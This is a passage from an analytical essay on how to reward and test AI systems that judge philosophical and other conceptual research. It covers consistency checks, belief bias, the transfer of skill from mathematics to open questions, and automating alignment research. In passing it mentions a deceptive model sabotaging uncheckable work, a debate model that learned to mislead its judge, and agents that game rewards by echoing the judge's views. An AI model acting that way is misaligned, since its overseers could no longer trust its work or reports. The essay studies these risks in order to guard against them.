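The left side is 100 per cent and the right side is 50 per cent. But the model can satisfy this constraint too by treating each simple claim as a separate coin toss, so that any two claims have a 25 per cent chance of both being true. Its probabilities still don't indicate which claims are true.

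A model with definite but absurd views can also pass. Let A be the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true, and B the claim that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

| Model | P(A) | P(not A) | P(A and B) | P(A and not B) | Satisfies all three constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | No |
| Treats claims as coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | Yes |
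| Trusts Aunt Dahlia | 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | Yes |

Adding more consistency constraints won't help. Any assignment of probabilities to the ways the world could be satisfies every law of probability, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The laws rule out contradictory views but don't show which consistent view is more accurate. The forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and those who put it at 0.12 per cent could both get perfect scores for consistency.

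Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself has a similar weakness. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists majority voting among rewards that don't require knowing the correct answer. The model answers a question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its most common answer. This can work in mathematics if wrong answers vary enough that the correct one is the most common. But if a model says yes 60 per cent of the time when asked whether utilitarianism is true, it would learn to say yes nearly always, without having encountered a new argument.

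### Which answer should change?

Consistency checks are more useful for finding problems than for rewarding solutions. Suppose a report gives a 70 per cent chance that debate training will improve judgment in philosophy. Elsewhere, it says the training can work only if critics expose errors that judges miss, and it gives a 50 per cent chance that they will. A conclusion can't be more probable than something it requires, so the report contradicts itself. A citation check would miss this because every cited source could still support the claim attributed to it.

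The agent could lower the 70, raise the 50 or give up the claim that the improvement depends on critics. A reward for consistency alone is the same in all three cases, so training would favour whichever change is easiest to learn. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to make their explanations agree with their behaviour, lets developers hold one side fixed. For instance, if the stated principles are right, developers can train only the behaviour. On a contested question, though, people often disagree about which side to hold fixed. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, some philosophers give up the principle and others give up the intuition.

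A contradiction is therefore best treated as a reason for the agent to reread its evidence for both numbers. The agent could then explain which one it changed and why, and a judge could assess the explanation. A developer could also penalize contradictions that remain, provided the rest of the reward depends on what the report says about the question. Otherwise the agent would score best by making vague claims, or very few. Some types of constraint should be kept out of training, since Paleka and colleagues found that improvement on one type often didn't carry over to others. If violations fall only on the types used in training, the model has learned to pass those checks and its reasoning is probably no more coherent than before.

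## Do these signals carry over to literatures where no answer is known?

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics, code or factual questions. Expecting the same rewards to work in philosophy means assuming that whatever made them work is also present in philosophy. The research agent's argument in the first section relied on the same kind of assumption.

A developer could support the assumption that these signals carry over by studying how training on questions with known answers affects a model's work on questions without them. The developer could also test the signals directly on contested texts, in ways that don't require knowing who is right.

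### Automating the checkable research first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number has improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. The next category, "normal science", includes biology, physics and mathematics. Judging whether an experiment was well designed is less clear-cut than checking a number, but new data and formal checks keep correcting the judgments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. This category is slightly wider than Cooper and colleagues' conceptual questions, because it includes forecasts whose answers will come too late to help.

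Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Work can also change category. Carlsmith lists the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues as conceptual, but other researchers have since tested it.

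The argument about alignment research then goes roughly as follows:

1. People have a good record of evaluating empirical science, and much alignment research is empirical science with fast experiments and unusually good access to the thing under study.
2. So developers can probably automate this part first, at the level of the best human researchers.
3. Evaluating conceptual research raises many empirical questions, such as whether debate helps judges and how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
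4. So automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on these questions, and the results would help to automate the conceptual part.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that the signals will carry over but doesn't think it's guaranteed. A large team of average crowdworkers might never be able to evaluate new work in string theory, however many AI debates they watched. The argument also depends on models not deliberately deceiving their developers, since a deceptive model could behave well in every experiment and sabotage the work that nobody can check.

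There is now good evidence for the second step. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. For all ten, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

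Even here, one signal was not enough, because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several. Chen and colleagues also chose these problems because benchmarks can measure them, so success on them is weak evidence about the third and fourth steps.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Even well-meaning agents would then make errors that nobody detects, and these could add up to a convincing but wrong case that a system is safe. I think this is a serious problem for the third step. Even if an agent ran a flawless experiment on debate in mathematics, somebody would still have to decide what it implies about philosophy, and that decision is fuzzy. Further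 experiments can correct some of these decisions, but only if someone suspects a mistake.

Philosophy may be harder than other conceptual research. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers the possibility that there is no objectively correct way to extend human concepts to new cases. For example, people asking whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may care about answering in *their* way, even if other ways of extending their moral practices are equally coherent. If so, there is little reason to expect that a reward that teaches a model to prove theorems will also teach it to extend moral concepts as people would. Human ratings could teach this, but they would also teach the raters' idiosyncrasies.

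Carlsmith therefore suggests starting with empirical work and some of the conceptual work, such as building safety cases, and leaving the most human-specific philosophy until later. One exception is the question of what counts as manipulation, which developers can't postpone because advanced models will be in a position to manipulate the people they work with.

### Rewarding insights that are easy to check

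One reply is that many conceptual insights are hard to find but easy to check. For example, noticing that the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment ruled only on final answers takes some thought, but anyone can confirm it by reading the judge's instructions. A developer could reward a model for each insight that passes a check, without a general method for evaluating philosophy.

Rewarding models for finding conceptual problems in literatures where no answer is known would probably produce some useful insights. A person can check a model's claim that an experiment measures the wrong thing, but if the model reports that nothing is wrong, nobody can confirm that it hasn't missed something. If a paper has five conceptual problems and the model finds the two easiest, it gets full credit for those two and loses nothing for missing the other three, because nobody knows about them.

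Comparing the model with an independent reader gives a rough idea of how much it misses. Suppose the model finds 20 real problems in a set of papers, an expert finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The model found two-thirds of the expert's problems. If it finds two-thirds of all problems, there are about

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two readers found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. But this method assumes that the two readers miss different things. If both overlook an assumption because everyone in the field shares it, the estimate will be too low, and those omissions matter most.

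The reward would also favour the observations that are quickest to confirm. Checking whether a claim matches a measurement takes minutes, while assessing whether a field has framed its question badly may take years. A model of roughly human ability might also find it easier to learn a few stock observations that usually pass than to look for new insights.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other fields have similar difficulties. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or design better models also need to evaluate fuzzy work, so they have strong reasons to solve the problem. But they may solve it too late, and a mistake in a safety argument can do far more harm than a failed training run.

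### Does practice on checkable tasks improve judgment?

Developers would need none of this if training on mathematics and code also made models better judges of philosophy. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models on LMCA, their dataset of expert-rated critiques. Each pair set a model using extended reasoning against the same model, or a close relative, without it. Extended reasoning lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The average error fell by only about 0.001, from roughly 0.12. Even the largest changes, about 0.015, were within the margin of error.

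Their best guess is that models learn extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. The models without extended reasoning also wrote out an analysis before giving their ratings, so extended reasoning may have had little to add. Switching it off also doesn't undo the training. If practice on mathematics had improved a model's judgment in general, the model might do better in both modes, and comparing them wouldn't show the improvement.

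A newer comparison, the small test that preceded *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, was more favourable to reasoning. Written reasoning helped Opus 4.8 more than it helped the weaker Qwen. The test compared written reasoning with giving a rating immediately, without written analysis, so it shows that thinking a critique through helps a strong model. This is compatible with the 2025 finding.

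Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily, which shows that newer models judge arguments better, but not which part of their training caused the improvement. Their judgment still seems to lag behind skills that are easier to check. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 METR report, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts, but anecdotes suggested that the agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify.

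To isolate the effect of training, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the reward. They rewarded some copies for matching known answers and others according to the score of a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation, in per cent.

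| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, known answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, known answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematical answers carried over to conversation, but it achieved only 45 per cent of the gain from training on conversation directly on AlpacaEval, and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard. Using more prompts with known answers doesn't seem to close the gap. An existing model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the copy trained on mathematics.

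Surprisingly, transfer in the other direction was almost complete. The copy trained on conversation never saw a reference answer, yet it did nearly as well on MATH500 as the copy trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already capture something about correctness. The result is encouraging for rewards that rely on a judge, since training with them need not make a model worse at questions with known answers.

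These results come from small models in conversation, with a language model judging which response won. A response can win because it is friendly or well organised, and a reward model trained on people's preferences has an obvious advantage in a test of preferences. The experiment did not measure whether the trained models became better at judging arguments. Still, if rewards for known answers don't carry over fully to ordinary conversation, it would be optimistic to expect them to carry over fully to philosophy.

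### Belief bias

A judge can also be good at logic and still go wrong when it cares about the conclusion. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an inference by whether its conclusion is believable or welcome. Compare two arguments:

- All birds have wings. Robins have wings. Therefore, robins are birds.
- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore, penguins can fly.

The first argument is easy to accept because robins are birds, even though it is invalid. The second is valid, but it is tempting to reject because penguins can't fly. It is sensible to doubt one of its premises, but a mistake to deny that the conclusion follows from them.

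Psychologists have studied this bias in people for decades. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes earlier work that found it in language models too. For example, when models had to choose between conclusions, they tended to pick the plausible one whether or not it followed from the premises.

The best models now show little of this bias on simple arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms (short arguments like those about birds) and three variants of each. Twelve of the models did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but under 2 points for the top models and as high as 46.9 for weaker ones.

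A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, measured the bias with 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), it scored systems by

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much believability sways the answers. If it is measured in percentage points, a system with 95 per cent accuracy scores 95 with no content effect and 56 with an effect of one point. This penalty is very harsh, since one mistake in a group of 50 syllogisms changes that group's accuracy by two points. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the formula can penalise accurate systems with little bias too heavily when samples are small.

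Some entrants dealt with the bias by removing the content. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced each syllogism to its abstract structure, and the content effects fell substantially. This works because the validity of a syllogism depends only on its form. But most arguments in a contested literature depend on whether the evidence is sufficient, which nobody can judge without knowing what the evidence is.

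A model that overcomes belief bias on syllogisms may still show it when judging philosophical arguments. With a syllogism, it can check the form and correct its first judgment. No such check exists for whether a thought experiment is a strong enough reason to reject utilitarianism, so the model's opinion of utilitarianism can influence its judgment without producing an identifiable error.

### Hiding answers that already exist

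Four tests could show whether a signal works where no answer is known. The most familiar is to withhold known answers. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then testing whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment was a version of this test, and it revealed that a model had learned to mislead its judge.

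The test can expose a bad signal, but a good result doesn't show that the signal will work in another field. Testing it in a series of increasingly distant fields would provide more evidence. Carlsmith describes training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn how it might do on problems they can't. A developer could start with mathematical proofs, continue with physics, and end with the informal arguments that mathematicians gave for and against a conjecture before anyone settled it. Judging those arguments is more like judging philosophy, because both require weighing considerations without a proof.

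If the signal's accuracy fell from 90 per cent on proofs to 80 per cent in physics and 60 per cent on the informal arguments, a developer should expect little from it in philosophy. Accuracy of 90 per cent in all three fields would give the developer much more reason to trust it there. Even then, moral philosophy might differ from all three if Carlsmith is right that parts of it are specific to human beings.

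### Planting flaws in contested texts

A developer can also test a signal without knowing any answer, by damaging one step of a good philosophical argument and checking whether the damaged version gets a lower score. Carlsmith proposes this too, with subtly bad arguments that people can't at first tell from good ones.

Suppose an argument about debate training uses "good judgment" to mean giving correct verdicts. The developer could change one later step so that the phrase means moral wisdom there. Philosophers on both sides should agree that this version is worse. The developer should also make harmless edits of about the same length to other copies, because otherwise a signal might pass just by scoring unedited text higher.

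A signal that misses such flaws is unlikely to be a good reward for reasoning. Even a signal that catches them may miss subtler flaws, and the test doesn't show how it would score a step that philosophers dispute.

The test resembles planting flaws to train a critic, but here the flaws have to stay out of training. Earlier experiments planted them in research reports and scientific papers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) did something similar in debates with human judges, where one side used fallacies, jargon, excessive length or anchoring (an early mention that skews later judgments). The judges' verdicts shifted towards that side, and the overall effect was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Only a small fraction of the judges saw each kind of manipulation, so it is less clear how much the fallacies contributed. But if planted fallacies do help a side win,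 a reward based on those verdicts would teach models to use them.

### Reversing the conclusion

One way to test a judge for belief bias is to keep the form of an argument the same and change its conclusion. For example, in one text, eight of twelve studies found fewer accidents after a government introduced licences, so licences probably improve safety. In the other, eight of the twelve found more accidents, so licences probably reduce safety. If the studies are fictional and equally good, both inferences are equally strong, and a fair judge should give them about the same score.

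This test is easy to pass for the wrong reason, because a judge that gives every text 0.5 shows no bias. A developer should therefore combine it with planted flaws. Suppose a judge gives these average scores:

| | Conclusion the judge likes | Conclusion the judge dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Argument with a planted flaw | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A good argument adds 0.3 to the judge's score, and the favored conclusion adds 0.2. The judge therefore still scores a good argument for the disfavored conclusion 0.1 higher than a flawed argument for the favored one. That ranking would reverse if the conclusion counted for more than the quality of the argument.

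This judge would be a worse reward than the ranking suggests. An agent that already argues well can gain another 0.2 by switching to the judge's side, which is much easier than finding a better argument. Training would therefore push the agent's reports towards the judge's opinions, even though the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones.

Real arguments are harder to reverse than invented ones. Reversing an argument for free will, for example, may require less plausible premises, so a difference in scores doesn't necessarily show bias. Asking the judge to assume the premises and rate only the inference would help. A judge that passes the test may still be biased on topics the test didn't cover.

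The syllogism studies ran this test on arguments where validity is clear. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closer to contested questions. Models argued both for and against their own earlier opinions, and a judge model tended to rate the arguments against those opinions as clearer, more relevant and better supported. But the models wrote a new argument for each side, so the form of the argument changed along with the position. The models may have written better arguments for positions they had rejected, or the judge may have preferred those positions.

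### Freezing verdicts until evidence arrives

The last test is to record a signal's scores now and compare them with later evidence. Before anyone tests debate training on philosophy, a developer could have the LMCA judge score 50 arguments about whether the training will work. The developer would publish the scores, save the exact version of the judge, and state which results would support which arguments. Nobody could then adjust the judge to fit the outcome or reinterpret a failed argument's prediction.

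As a similar safeguard, Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe and justify its method in a short paper, which the system froze before the agent saw any results. The test would instead freeze a verdict on an argument. Forecasting tournaments are closer to this test because they record predictions in advance, but they score the forecasts, not a judge's ratings of the arguments behind them.

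If highly rated arguments turned out right more often than lower-rated ones across many disputes, that would be direct evidence that the signal tracks more than the judge's taste. The disputes would need to be independent, since one experiment on debate training might bear on all 50 arguments at once. The test also covers only the parts of a literature that later evidence can check.

Carlsmith suggests two ways to avoid the wait. Developers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and then test it on what happened next, though such training is expensive. Or they could build a simulated civilisation, have models argue about which policies would work there, and run it forward to see which models were right. They could repeat the simulation as often as necessary and get an answer to every policy dispute. But a judge might do well just by learning how the simulation works.
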